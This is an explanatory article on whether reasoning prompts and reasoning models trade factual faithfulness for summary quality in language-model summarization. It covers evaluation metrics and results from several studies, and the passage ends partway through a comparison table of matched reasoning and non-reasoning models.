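# Summary quality and factual faithfulness in language-model summarization: whether explicit prompting trades one for the other

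## What summary quality and faithfulness mean and how they are measured

Automatic summarization turns a document, conversation or table into a shorter text that keeps the main content. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, while abstractive systems, including most uses of large language models, write new ones. Writing new sentences makes it possible to compress several source sentences into one, but it can also introduce claims that appear nowhere in the source.

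The number of such claims may depend on how the user words the request. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared short, plain instructions with prompts that make a model work through intermediate steps before giving a summary. They reported a trade-off between "summary quality" and "factual faithfulness". The more elaborate prompts often brought summaries closer to human-written ones, but could weaken their grounding in the source. The interpretation of this finding depends on which of several meanings "quality" has.

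### Five properties of a summary

*Fluency* is how natural and readable a text is, whatever its content. *Reference similarity* is how similar a summary is to a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same source. *Completeness* is how much of the source's key content the summary covers, and *conciseness* is how little else it contains. *Faithfulness* is how fully the source supports the summary's content.

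An invented news item shows how far these can come apart.

> Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs, because engineers had found cracks in two of its supports. The bridge will close on 1 May and should reopen in September. Until then, buses will run along Station Road.

Suppose an editor wrote this reference summary: "The council will close the Mill Lane bridge in May for repairs after engineers found cracks." Suppose also that three systems produced these:

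- Paraphrase: "Harwick is shutting its Mill Lane crossing from 1 May because two supports have cracked."
- Near copy: "The council will close the Mill Lane bridge in June for repairs after engineers found rust."
- Notes: "Council vote, bridge close 1 May. Two supports cracks. Buses Station Road."

The near copy reads as well as the reference, but it contains two unfaithful details. "June" contradicts the source, while "rust" is plausible for a cracked bridge but unsupported by the source. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations. The notes are unpleasant to read, but they are entirely faithful and cover more of the story than either of the other two summaries.

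Faithfulness is also different from truth. A summary can be correct and still be unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. If a summary of that passage states that water is odorless, it is correct but still counts as a hallucination. A faithful summary of a false document, on the other hand, repeats the document's falsehoods.

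### Comparing a summary with a reference

ROUGE, the oldest of the measures still in wide use, counts shared wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and ROUGE-N recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the summary:

$$\text{ROUGE-N recall} = \frac{\text{reference n-grams that also occur in the summary}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L replaces the numerator with the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. Yuan and Zhang report the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The reference about the bridge has 16 words and 15 pairs of adjacent words. The near copy differs from it in two words, so it matches 14 of the 16 words. Those changes break three pairs ("in May", "May for" and "found cracks"), so it matches 12 of the 15. The table below gives the same counts for all three summaries,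 using exact word matches. Its last two columns show how many of each summary's separate claims the source supports and how many of five key facts the summary conveys (the closure, the cracked supports, the 1 May date, the September reopening and the bus diversion).

| Summary | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | Claims supported | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3/16 = 0.19 | 1/15 = 0.07 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
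| Near copy | 14/16 = 0.88 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 14/16 = 0.88 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Notes | 5/16 = 0.31 | 0/15 = 0 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

The unfaithful summary scores much higher on ROUGE. ROUGE does not check summaries against the source, and the two incorrect words in the near copy lower its score no more than two harmless synonyms would.

ROUGE does not measure fluency either. The paraphrase is good English but scores 0.07, hardly better than the notes. People have long read ROUGE as a measure of fluency, and Lin (2004), who devised it, stated in slides that versions counting runs of two or more words estimate "the fluency of summaries". The idea is partly reasonable, because garbled text seldom reproduces the word order of good prose. This old reading may be one reason people still confuse fluency with reference similarity. Yuan and Zhang write that some of their prompts "tend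 to improve linguistic fluency and reference-based scores", but they measured reference similarity and report no fluency scores, either automatic or human.

BERTScore is more forgiving of synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, start from a failing of word counts: set against the reference "people like foreign cars", the older measures rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their remedy is to run both texts through a language model that turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector reflecting its meaning in context. Each token in the reference *x* then pairs up with the most similar token in the summary *y*, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Averaging over the reference gives recall, averaging over the summary gives precision, and F1 combines the two:

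$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y}\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x}\cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

"Shutting" would now earn credit for matching "close", and "crossing" for matching "bridge". The same tolerance is a weakness for checking facts. "June" and "May" occur in much the same contexts, so swapping them makes the near copy false but probably lowers its score only slightly.

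Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow part of their theoretical range of −1 to 1, because even unrelated sentences score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the geometry of the vectors. They suggest rescaling each score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where the baseline *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences. With a baseline of 0.80, for example, scores of 0.83 and 0.86 become 0.15 and 0.30. Yuan and Zhang's system averages all lie between 82 and 87 on a scale of 100, so a three-point gap between them is larger than it looks. Zhang and colleagues tested their measure on machine translation and image captions, not on summaries.

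Flaws in the reference summary affect both ROUGE and BERTScore. The editor's summary of the bridge story leaves out the reopening and the buses, so a system that includes them gets no credit and may lose precision. Real references also have gaps and can even contain hallucinations.

### Comparing a summary with its source

Measures of faithfulness compare a summary with its source instead of with a reference summary. Several use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, and they did badly when given a whole document and a whole summary at once. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) made them useful for this task by splitting both texts into sentences. For every pair, an NLI model estimates the probability that the source sentence entails the summary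 sentence. Each summary sentence keeps its highest score, and the average of those scores is the score for the summary. In the paper's worked example, three summary sentences have highest scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. The 0.04 identifies a sentence that the source does not support, yet the model estimated the probability of entailment at 0.91 when given both texts whole.

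Because that version depends on single extreme values, Laban and colleagues also trained SummaC-Conv. It sorts all the entailment scores for a summary sentence into a histogram of 50 bins, and a small learned layer turns the histogram into one number. SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on each class, so guessing yields 50%. Laban and colleagues count accurate information that is not in the source as inconsistent, which matches the definition of faithfulness above.

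SummaC compares sentences in pairs, so it can miss support that is spread across several source sentences. For example, "Buses will use Station Road from 1 May" follows from the second and third sentences of the bridge story together, but from neither alone. SummaC also doesn't distinguish contradictions from unsupported additions, because both lack entailment. Averaging the sentence scores can also hide an error, since nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89.

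AlignScore works with larger pieces of the source. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it as using a RoBERTa language model, trained on data from seven tasks including NLI, question answering and fact verification, to score how well two texts align. AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the summary into sentences, takes each sentence's highest score across the chunks, and averages these scores. The whole bridge story fits in one chunk, so the sentence about the buses would have its evidence in one place. Evidence scattered over a long report would still fall into different chunks, and averaging hides isolated errors, as it does in SummaC.

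Researchers can use SummaC and AlignScore to rank systems, but neither score is a percentage of true sentences or a measure of how often summaries are wrong. In Yuan and Zhang's results without worked examples, the plain prompt averages about 34 on SummaC and 72 on AlignScore for the same summaries.

Counting atomic facts comes closer to that. An atomic fact is a short statement that makes a single claim and can stand alone. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had one language model break each summary into atomic facts and then check each fact against the source. Faithfulness is the share of facts that the source supports. The near copy contains four facts: the council will close the bridge, the closure is for repairs, it starts in June, and engineers found rust. The source supports two of them, so the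 near copy's faithfulness is 50%.

Zhou and colleagues measure completeness and conciseness in a similar way. They list the key facts in the source, with a model proposing facts and people deciding on the doubtful ones. Completeness is the share of key facts that some sentence in the summary supports. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that support at least one key fact. This conciseness measure is coarse, because the near copy's only sentence conveys the closure and so scores 100% even though half its content is wrong. They did not measure fluency because they consider current models already good at it.

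A percentage of facts is easy to interpret, but it gives every fact the same weight, whether the error concerns an adjective or the dose of a drug. If the splitting step drops a condition ("if the weather holds"), that condition goes unchecked. The checker is a model and makes mistakes too; the one Zhou and colleagues chose reached a balanced accuracy of 87% against human labels. No faithfulness measure penalizes omissions, so "The council voted on Tuesday" counts as a perfectly faithful summary of the bridge story, even though it is useless.

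The simplest method to set up is a model judge, a language model that receives the source, the summary and a rubric and returns a score. Yuan and Zhang used a version called G-Eval to rate completeness, conciseness and faithfulness, and had two doctoral students apply the same rubric on a scale from 1 to 5. A model judge can consider the whole text at once and distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. But a score alone doesn't list the errors, so readers can't tell whether a 4 reflects one wrong date or several vague phrases. Judges can also be far too generous. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, try to make the judge more reliable by giving it human-annotated examples of hallucinations.

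### Counting facts and counting summaries

Across the 28 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, average faithfulness ran from 91.0% to 96.4% of facts. Those look like high marks. A person who reads a single summary, however, wants to know whether there is anything wrong in it, and that is a different quantity. If each fact has a probability *p* of being supported, and errors are independent of one another, then a summary with *n* facts contains at least one error with probability

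$$1 - p^{\,n}$$

If each fact in a summary independently has probability *p* = 0.96 of being correct, a summary of ten facts has about a 34% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary of twenty facts about 56%. Zhou and colleagues extracted 1.1 million facts from 50,400 summaries. That is about 22 facts per summary, which would make the chance about 59%.

Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation, but they may well cluster, since a model that misreads who is speaking in a conversation can get several facts wrong. The percentage of unsupported facts alone is therefore not enough to determine how many summaries are flawed. With ten facts per summary and 4% of all facts unsupported, the share of flawed summaries could be as low as 4%, if every fact in each flawed summary were unsupported, or as high as 40%, if no summary had more than one error.

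Comparisons of prompts depend on whether errors are counted per fact or per summary. If each fact has a 96% chance of being accurate and errors are independent, a prompt that lengthens summaries from ten facts to twenty raises the share of summaries with at least one error from 34% to 56%, although accuracy per fact is unchanged. Small differences per fact also become larger per summary. At twenty facts, a fall in accuracy per fact from 96% to 95% raises the share of flawed summaries from 56% to 64%. Two studies of the same prompt can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one counts errors per fact and the other per summary, even if both count correctly.

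### Which unsupported claims count

FaithBench, a benchmark by Bao and colleagues, counts whole summaries and grades the errors in them. Annotators marked suspect passages in 750 summaries from ten models and sorted the passages into classes.

- *Questionable* content is a matter on which readers may differ, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.
- *Benign* hallucinations are clearly absent from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them, and a reader would accept or even welcome them. One example supplies President Biden's first name where the source has only the surname.
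- *Unwanted* hallucinations are the rest. They are *intrinsic* if the source contradicts them, like "June" in the bridge story, and *extrinsic* if the source neither supports nor implies them and they are not factual either, like "rust" (assuming the bridge has none).

Each summary then takes the worst label that any part of it received, with unwanted as the worst, followed by questionable and benign.

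The results change a good deal depending on which classes count as hallucinations. When only unwanted hallucinations were counted, 40% of the summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o were flawed, against 44% for its older GPT-3.5-Turbo. When questionable and benign content was also counted, the figures were 67% and 61%, so the older model did better. All these rates are high because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked cases on which automatic detectors disagreed. Annotators found the borderline classes hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.75 on summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, and as low as 0.58 when a middle class was included.

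Under a strict definition of faithfulness, anything a summary adds that the source does not support counts as unfaithful, even if it is harmless. This is the right definition for testing whether a prompt makes a summary depart from its source. But a higher count of unsupported claims does not by itself mean that readers are worse off, because some of the additions may be background they would otherwise have had to look up.

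### Plain prompts, reasoning prompts and reasoning models

A plain prompt is a short instruction that the model answers in one pass. Zhou and colleagues used "Summarize the above conversation"; Yuan and Zhang call their version "Vanilla". An explicit reasoning prompt, or a chain of them, adds intermediate steps such as planning, extracting sentences, answering questions, citing evidence or revising a draft. Yuan and Zhang tested eight such strategies. Either kind of prompt can be zero-shot, with no worked examples, or two-shot, with two. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, o3 or GPT-5, is trained to reason internally before it answers, so it doesn't need these steps in the prompt. Yuan and Zhang therefore gave these three models the plain instruction and ran all eight explicit strategies on GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Some newer models are hybrids that let users switch reasoning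 on or off. Zhou and colleagues ran several of them both ways, which lets them compare the same model with and without reasoning.

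## The case that explicit reasoning prompts trade faithfulness for quality

Writing out intermediate steps helps language models with mathematics, where the model has to derive an answer that isn't in the question, but everything that belongs in a summary is already in the source. Yuan and Zhang therefore argue that summarizing requires compression rather than derivation, so methods that work on logic puzzles may not carry over.

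Explicit reasoning prompts may also make summaries less faithful. The model writes a plan, a set of answers or a critique, then works from it. An error or embellishment in that text can pass into the summary, and the more closely the summary follows the text, the less it depends on the source. But the same steps may help the model select what an editor would have selected, which would bring the summary closer to the reference. If both effects are real, explicit reasoning prompts improve quality but reduce faithfulness.

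### Twelve systems and 800 documents

The main evidence is a comparison by Yuan and Zhang, whose final version appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. They ran twelve systems on the same documents: GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt and with each of the eight strategies, and the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 with the plain prompt alone. The nine GPT-4.1 systems differ only in procedure. A difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, however, could come from anything that distinguishes the two models, including their training data and writing style.

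The documents were 100 random samples from each of eight datasets. Four datasets contain short texts: news stories, messenger chats, Reddit posts and how-to articles from WikiHow. Three contain long texts: scientific papers, groups of related news articles, and passages from novels. The eighth contains tables from scientific papers, which the model must describe in words. Average source length ranges from 101 tokens for the chats to about 6,500 for the scientific papers. Each system summarized each document once.

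The plain prompt already includes instructions to preserve all essential facts, to be as concise as possible and to "avoid introducing information not present in the text". Nearly all the strategies include the same warning or a similar one, so the comparison tests the effect of adding steps rather than a warning.

### The eight strategies

Four of the strategies give the model extra material or tasks while it writes. *Chain of thought* is the simplest. For a news story, the prompt lists things to identify before writing: the people, organizations and places, the dates, the key events and the outcome. For the Harwick bridge story, these would include the council, the date of 1 May and the closure. The prompt tells the model to identify them "internally" and output only the summary. GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning phase, so it writes no intermediate text under this prompt, and the list serves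 as a checklist.

*Extract-then-abstract* takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model copies the most important sentences word for word, up to three from a very short document and 14 from one with more than 60 sentences. In the second, it receives those sentences with the document and writes a summary that paraphrases them.

*Question-answer guided* summarization has three steps. The model first writes four to eight questions about the document, such as "When will the bridge reopen?" It then answers them from the document alone and rates its confidence in each answer. Finally, it writes the summary, using the answers to decide what to cover and relying on the document for the facts.

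In *cited* summarization, the model receives the source as a numbered list of sentences. In one call, it must write the summary and, for each summary sentence, name one to three source sentences that support it, rate the strength of the support and explain why the point matters. The output format puts the summary before the citations, so the model probably looks for evidence after writing the summary.

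Two further strategies impose a structure. *Decomposition* splits the document into consecutive chunks, typically of 5 to 20 sentences. The model summarizes each chunk and notes a few supporting facts, then merges the chunk summaries into one. The merging prompt contains the chunk summaries and supporting facts but not the document. In *plan-then-write*, the model drafts a plan that specifies the document type, goal, audience, style, suitable length, and three to five kinds of information to cover. A second call supplies the document and the plan and instructs the model to follow the plan strictly.

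The last two strategies rely on the model's own evaluations. *Iterative refinement* begins with a summary from the plain prompt. The model scores it from 1 to 5 and suggests what to add, remove, rephrase or shorten. A further call applies these suggestions, with an instruction to ignore any that would introduce a hallucination. The cycle repeats until the summary scores 5 and the model suggests no more changes, or until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

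In *self-consistency*, the model writes three summaries with the plain prompt, at a setting that lets its wording vary. A model judge scores all three, weighting faithfulness and coverage at 35% each and coherence and concision at 15% each. The highest-scoring summary is used unchanged, so every final summary is one that the plain prompt produced.

### The zero-shot scores

The table gives each system's average over the eight datasets, without worked examples. The first two measures compare the summary with the reference, and the last two compare it with the source.

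| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.2 | 85.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 |
| Chain of thought | 17.5 | 84.9 | 33.0 | 60.9 |
| Extract-then-abstract | 19.7 | 86.1 | 33.8 | 61.7 |
| Question-answer guided | 18.7 | 85.2 | 32.1 | 62.1 |
| Cited | 19.0 | 86.1 | 33.6 | 62.2 |
| Decomposition | 17.4 | 85.1 | 30.7 | 67.3 |
| Plan-then-write | 16.8 | 84.9 | 29.5 | 60.3 |
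| Iterative refinement | 19.8 | 85.7 | 31.7 | 60.1 |
| Self-consistency | 19.9 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| o1 | 18.0 | 83.8 | 33.7 | 65.7 |
| o3 | 16.5 | 83.8 | 32.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 82.5 | 34.5 | 72.9 |

The best evidence for the view is in the two right-hand columns, where all eight strategies score below the plain prompt on both AlignScore and SummaC, even though the two measures work differently. The gap is 5 to 12 points on AlignScore and 0.3 to 4.6 points on SummaC, where it is sometimes negligible. The model and the documents were the same throughout.

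The gains in quality are less consistent. Self-consistency, iterative refinement and extract-then-abstract beat the plain prompt on both ROUGE and BERTScore, and cited summarization beats it on BERTScore only, all by at most one point. Chain of thought, decomposition and plan-then-write score below the plain prompt on all four measures, while question-answer guided summarization matches it on BERTScore and scores below it on the other three. "Trade-off" fairly describes the results for only half the strategies, since the other half reduced faithfulness without improving quality.

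As evidence for the trade-off, Yuan and Zhang report a correlation of −0.685 between BERTScore and AlignScore across the twelve systems, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). But much of it comes from the three reasoning models, which have the lowest BERTScores and fairly high AlignScores. Among the nine GPT-4.1 systems alone, the correlation between the same averages is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few points. The full correlation mainly reflects a difference between OpenAI's models, so it adds little to the direct comparison of prompts.

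### The plain prompt as an outlier

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 scores well on both reference similarity and faithfulness, and Yuan and Zhang point out that it lies above the trend line. Its AlignScore is within a point of GPT-5's, while its BERTScore is 2.7 points higher. Compared with self-consistency, its BERTScore is one point lower and its AlignScore is twelve points higher. High reference similarity and high faithfulness are therefore compatible, at least at the level GPT-4.1 reaches. This result fits a narrower version of the view, in which GPT-4.1 starts with a good balance of the two and added steps worsen it.

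Even the narrower claim depends heavily on one row of the table. All eight comparisons use the plain prompt as the baseline, so if its AlignScore were too high, by chance or because of a processing error, all eight strategies would look less faithful. Two results suggest this may have happened. With two worked examples in the prompt, all eight strategies score above the plain prompt on AlignScore, though still below it on SummaC. The faithfulness scores for chain of thought are also identical to two decimal places with and without examples, which looks like a copying error.

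Self-consistency is the hardest result to explain on this view. Its AlignScore is the lowest in the table, but it involves no plan, extracted facts or revision that could introduce errors into the summary. It only selects among outputs of the plain prompt, with faithfulness as one of the two most heavily weighted criteria. Random variation in wording may make the summaries less faithful, or the judge may favor fuller summaries that include claims the source doesn't support. The score may also be misleading, since the two doctoral students who rated a sample of the summaries gave self-consistency and the plain prompt almost the same marks for faithfulness.

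### Yuan and Zhang's advice

When the prompt includes no worked examples, Yuan and Zhang recommend self-consistency or iterative refinement where quality matters most, and GPT-5 where factual consistency must be strict. They also name a best method for each dataset by averaging each system's ranks on the two quality measures and the two factual consistency measures.

| Documents | Best for quality | Best for faithfulness |
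|---|---|---|
| News stories | Cited | GPT-5 |
| Chats | Self-consistency | GPT-5 |
| Reddit posts | Self-consistency | Plain prompt |
| How-to articles | Cited | Extract-then-abstract |
| Scientific papers | Iterative refinement | Cited |
| Groups of news articles | Iterative refinement | GPT-5 |
| Novels | Iterative refinement | GPT-5 |
| Scientific tables | Self-consistency | GPT-5 |

Explicit strategies rank first for faithfulness on two of the eight datasets. Both strategies, extract-then-abstract and cited summarization, make the model point to particular sentences in the source. That fits the idea that the kind of step matters more than the number of steps, although two datasets are weak evidence for it.

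The advice is for readers willing to sacrifice one quality for the other. Someone who wants both would do better, on these averages, with the plain prompt and GPT-4.1. This is also cheaper, because it takes one call, while question-answer guided summarization takes three and self-consistency takes four (three summaries and a judgment). GPT-5's faithfulness scores fell when Yuan and Zhang raised its reasoning setting, so the recommendation of GPT-5 doesn't mean that more reasoning makes a summary more faithful.

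### Asking for accuracy

Independent tests of this view need to measure faithfulness separately from quality, and some related work does not. For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) compares prompting methods but estimates hallucination indirectly, from how closely a summary matches a reference text in wording and meaning.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had people check the summaries instead. They also varied the warning against errors, which Yuan and Zhang had held nearly constant. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, using three main prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt added the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy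 on other tasks. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

They looked for one kind of unfaithfulness, conclusions broader than those in the source. A summary could broaden a conclusion in three ways:

- by dropping the limits on whom a finding covers, so that a result about the patients in a trial becomes a statement about patients in general
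- by moving a result from the past tense to the present, as if it held everywhere and now
- by turning a description into a recommendation

One abstract reported that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". Two experts coded every text for such conclusions, and a third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95.

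Six models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts with each of the three prompts. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries per prompt contained at least one broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
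| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Average | 53 | 58 | 64 |

The accuracy prompt made five of the six models worse. In a regression over all the summaries of abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee found that it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 relative to the simple prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26 (p = 0.02). Odds are not the same as frequency. If a share of summaries *p* contains a broad conclusion, the odds are

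$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The number of affected ChatGPT-4o summaries rose from 65 in 100 to 80, an increase of less than a quarter, while the odds rose by a factor of about 2.2, from 1.9 to 4.0. The average in the table, which rose from 53 to 64, gives a better idea of what a reader would notice than the change in odds does.

The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall (p = 0.59), which counts somewhat against the view because this condition is the closest to an explicit reasoning prompt. But DeepSeek's count rose by 22, while LLaMA's fell by 13. The prompt also encourages the model to take steps without defining any, so it tests much less than a procedure like question-answer guided summarization would.

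Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a clear exception to the main finding. With the accuracy prompt, its count fell from 31 to 24, and the number of its summaries that introduced a broad conclusion where the original had none fell from 14 to 8.

Peters and Chin-Yee advise users to be wary of asking for accuracy in this way. They tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may affect a model much as trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one, but they stress that nobody has tested this. Another possible explanation is length. Their measure records whether a summary contains any broad conclusion, so longer summaries have more chances to include one, and their regression adjusts for temperature and repeat testing but not for length.

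The study shows that an instruction meant to improve accuracy can make summaries less faithful. It is only limited evidence of a trade-off, because it did not measure whether the summaries improved in other ways. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of summaries. That figure is for LLaMA 3.3 70B with the accuracy prompt, the worst combination in the study, and it counts conclusions that go beyond the original whether or not they are false.

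Some of self-consistency's loss may come from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, rather than from reasoning. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Yuan and Zhang ran their other GPT-4.1 strategies at 0 but had to raise the temperature to get three different candidates for self-consistency.

### Extracting facts before writing

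A test on medical notes comes closer to the strategies that add real steps. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts. Two doctors checked all 12,999 sentences in the notes against the transcripts, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They counted unsupported sentences as hallucinations and missing relevant information as omissions, and classed either as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

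In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts for writing a note from a transcript. The chain-of-thought prompt had the model break the transcript into short, separate facts and then write the note from those facts. The structured prompt had the model write the note directly from the transcript, using a template. The researchers also compared the structured prompt with a later, more detailed version.

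| Errors in 25 notes | Structured prompt | Facts extracted first | Refined structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 | not stated |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 | 74 |

Extracting facts before writing each note raised the number of hallucinations from about one in every three notes to two per note. Asgari and colleagues considered the increase so large that they did not put the method through a safety assessment. The two experiments also used different base prompts, so the increase may not be due entirely to fact extraction, but major hallucinations and major omissions also rose compared with the original baseline prompt.

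This is strong evidence that an intermediate step can damage faithfulness, but poor evidence for a trade, because the notes also became less complete. Major omissions nearly doubled, even though a list of facts should improve completeness. The most likely reason is that a model working from a list loses anything the list omits, along with the context that showed how the facts fit together. Most of Yuan and Zhang's strategies give the model the document at the final step, so they should be less prone to this problem. Decomposition is the exception, yet it had the highest AlignScore of the eight strategies.

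The refined prompt in the last column is evidence against such a trade in general. It added no reasoning steps but gave the model a more detailed template and style rules, such as to preserve quantities, to record important negative findings ("the patient has no fever") and to write "unknown" where the transcript doesn't give a problem's status. It also dropped a line telling the model that every decision was "life or death" and had to be 100% accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee's results might suggest that dropping the line helped, but Asgari and colleagues changed too many things at once for anyone to tell. In a separate series of four experiments with a different output format, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none, while total hallucinations went from 4 to 3. So longer and more explicit prompts do not in general make summaries less faithful. One comparison did show a mild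 trade, in which the refined prompt left out less than the original baseline but produced slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

The counts are small, and some of the differences are more reliable than others. If two prompts had the same underlying error rate, each major hallucination would be equally likely to come from either, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time. The refined prompt's apparent improvement in hallucinations could easily be luck. A split at least as uneven as 4 to 25 would occur about once in 10,000 times. Errors cluster within notes, so this figure somewhat overstates the certainty, but chance alone is still not a plausible explanation. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the baseline prompts, so their reported successes call for more caution than their results for a method they rejected.

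### The same idea with newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest models in the studies by Yuan and Zhang and by Peters and Chin-Yee date from 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit steps on five more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Crowd workers rated model and human summaries of the same 120 sources without knowing which was which. For each quality, Liu and colleagues report how often the human summary won, so a lower figure means the models did better.

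| Prompt | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Detailed instruction (default) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Chain of thought | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Self-correction | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With the chain-of-thought prompt, the models listed the three to five most important claims in the source, found the evidence for each, and wrote the summary from that list. With self-correction, they wrote a draft, checked it for inaccuracies, omissions and unjustified statements, and revised it. Both methods made the models slightly more competitive on faithfulness and informativeness but less competitive on conciseness, so any trade-off was between faithfulness and conciseness.

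The gains of three or four points from explicit steps could be noise. With 120 samples, a win rate of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.04, and averaging over five models reduces it only partly because all five summarized the same sources. But a loss of faithfulness as large as the one Asgari and colleagues found would have been hard to miss.

Two other findings by Liu and colleagues conflict with those of Peters and Chin-Yee. The detailed instruction, which for four of the five datasets forbade adding information absent from the source, did better on faithfulness than the minimal one. Temperature hardly mattered, with win rates of 0.68 at temperature 0 and 0.69 at both 0.3 and 0.7. But the two studies measured different things, and crowd workers judging overall faithfulness may not notice a change of tense or a missing limit on a conclusion.

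The contrast with the clinical notes is sharper because the methods are similar. In both studies the model listed facts or claims before writing, but the results went in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues used models about three years newer, had them look up evidence for each claim, and kept the source in view while the models wrote. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, and a user can specify the last two in the prompt.

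## The case that longer reasoning costs faithfulness, prompted or built in

If a written plan can carry an error into a summary, a model's built-in reasoning should be able to do the same. A reasoning model also produces text before it answers, and that text can include guesses about what a speaker meant or why something happened. On this view, explicit prompts lower faithfulness because they make the model reason more, and a model trained to reason has the same problem even with a plain prompt. Yuan and Zhang accept part of this view, warning that reasoning models can "over-think" a source, though they rank these models as the most faithful systems.

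If the view is right, then given the same prompt, a reasoning model should be less faithful than a similar model that doesn't reason. A single model should also become less faithful as it reasons for longer.

### Matched models on 1,800 conversations

The largest comparison comes from OmniCSEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues with 300 conversations from each of six settings: daily life, media interviews, film and television scripts, customer service, healthcare and meetings. Daily-life conversations average about 215 tokens and two speakers, while scripts average nearly 12,900 tokens and 19 speakers. All 28 models, half of them reasoning models, received the same one-line instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not one of the 28, then checked the facts in every summary.

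The table below compares models with and without reasoning in five pairs, which avoids most of the confounding from differences in size, training data and developer that would affect a comparison of all the models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base architecture, and each of the other four pairs consists of the thinking and non-thinking versions of one model. Each cell gives the score without reasoning and then with it, in percent.

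| Pair | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 60.1 → 71.7 | 75.8 → 83.4 | 96.2 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 → 68.9 | 76.9 → 83.6 | 95.3 → 93.9 |
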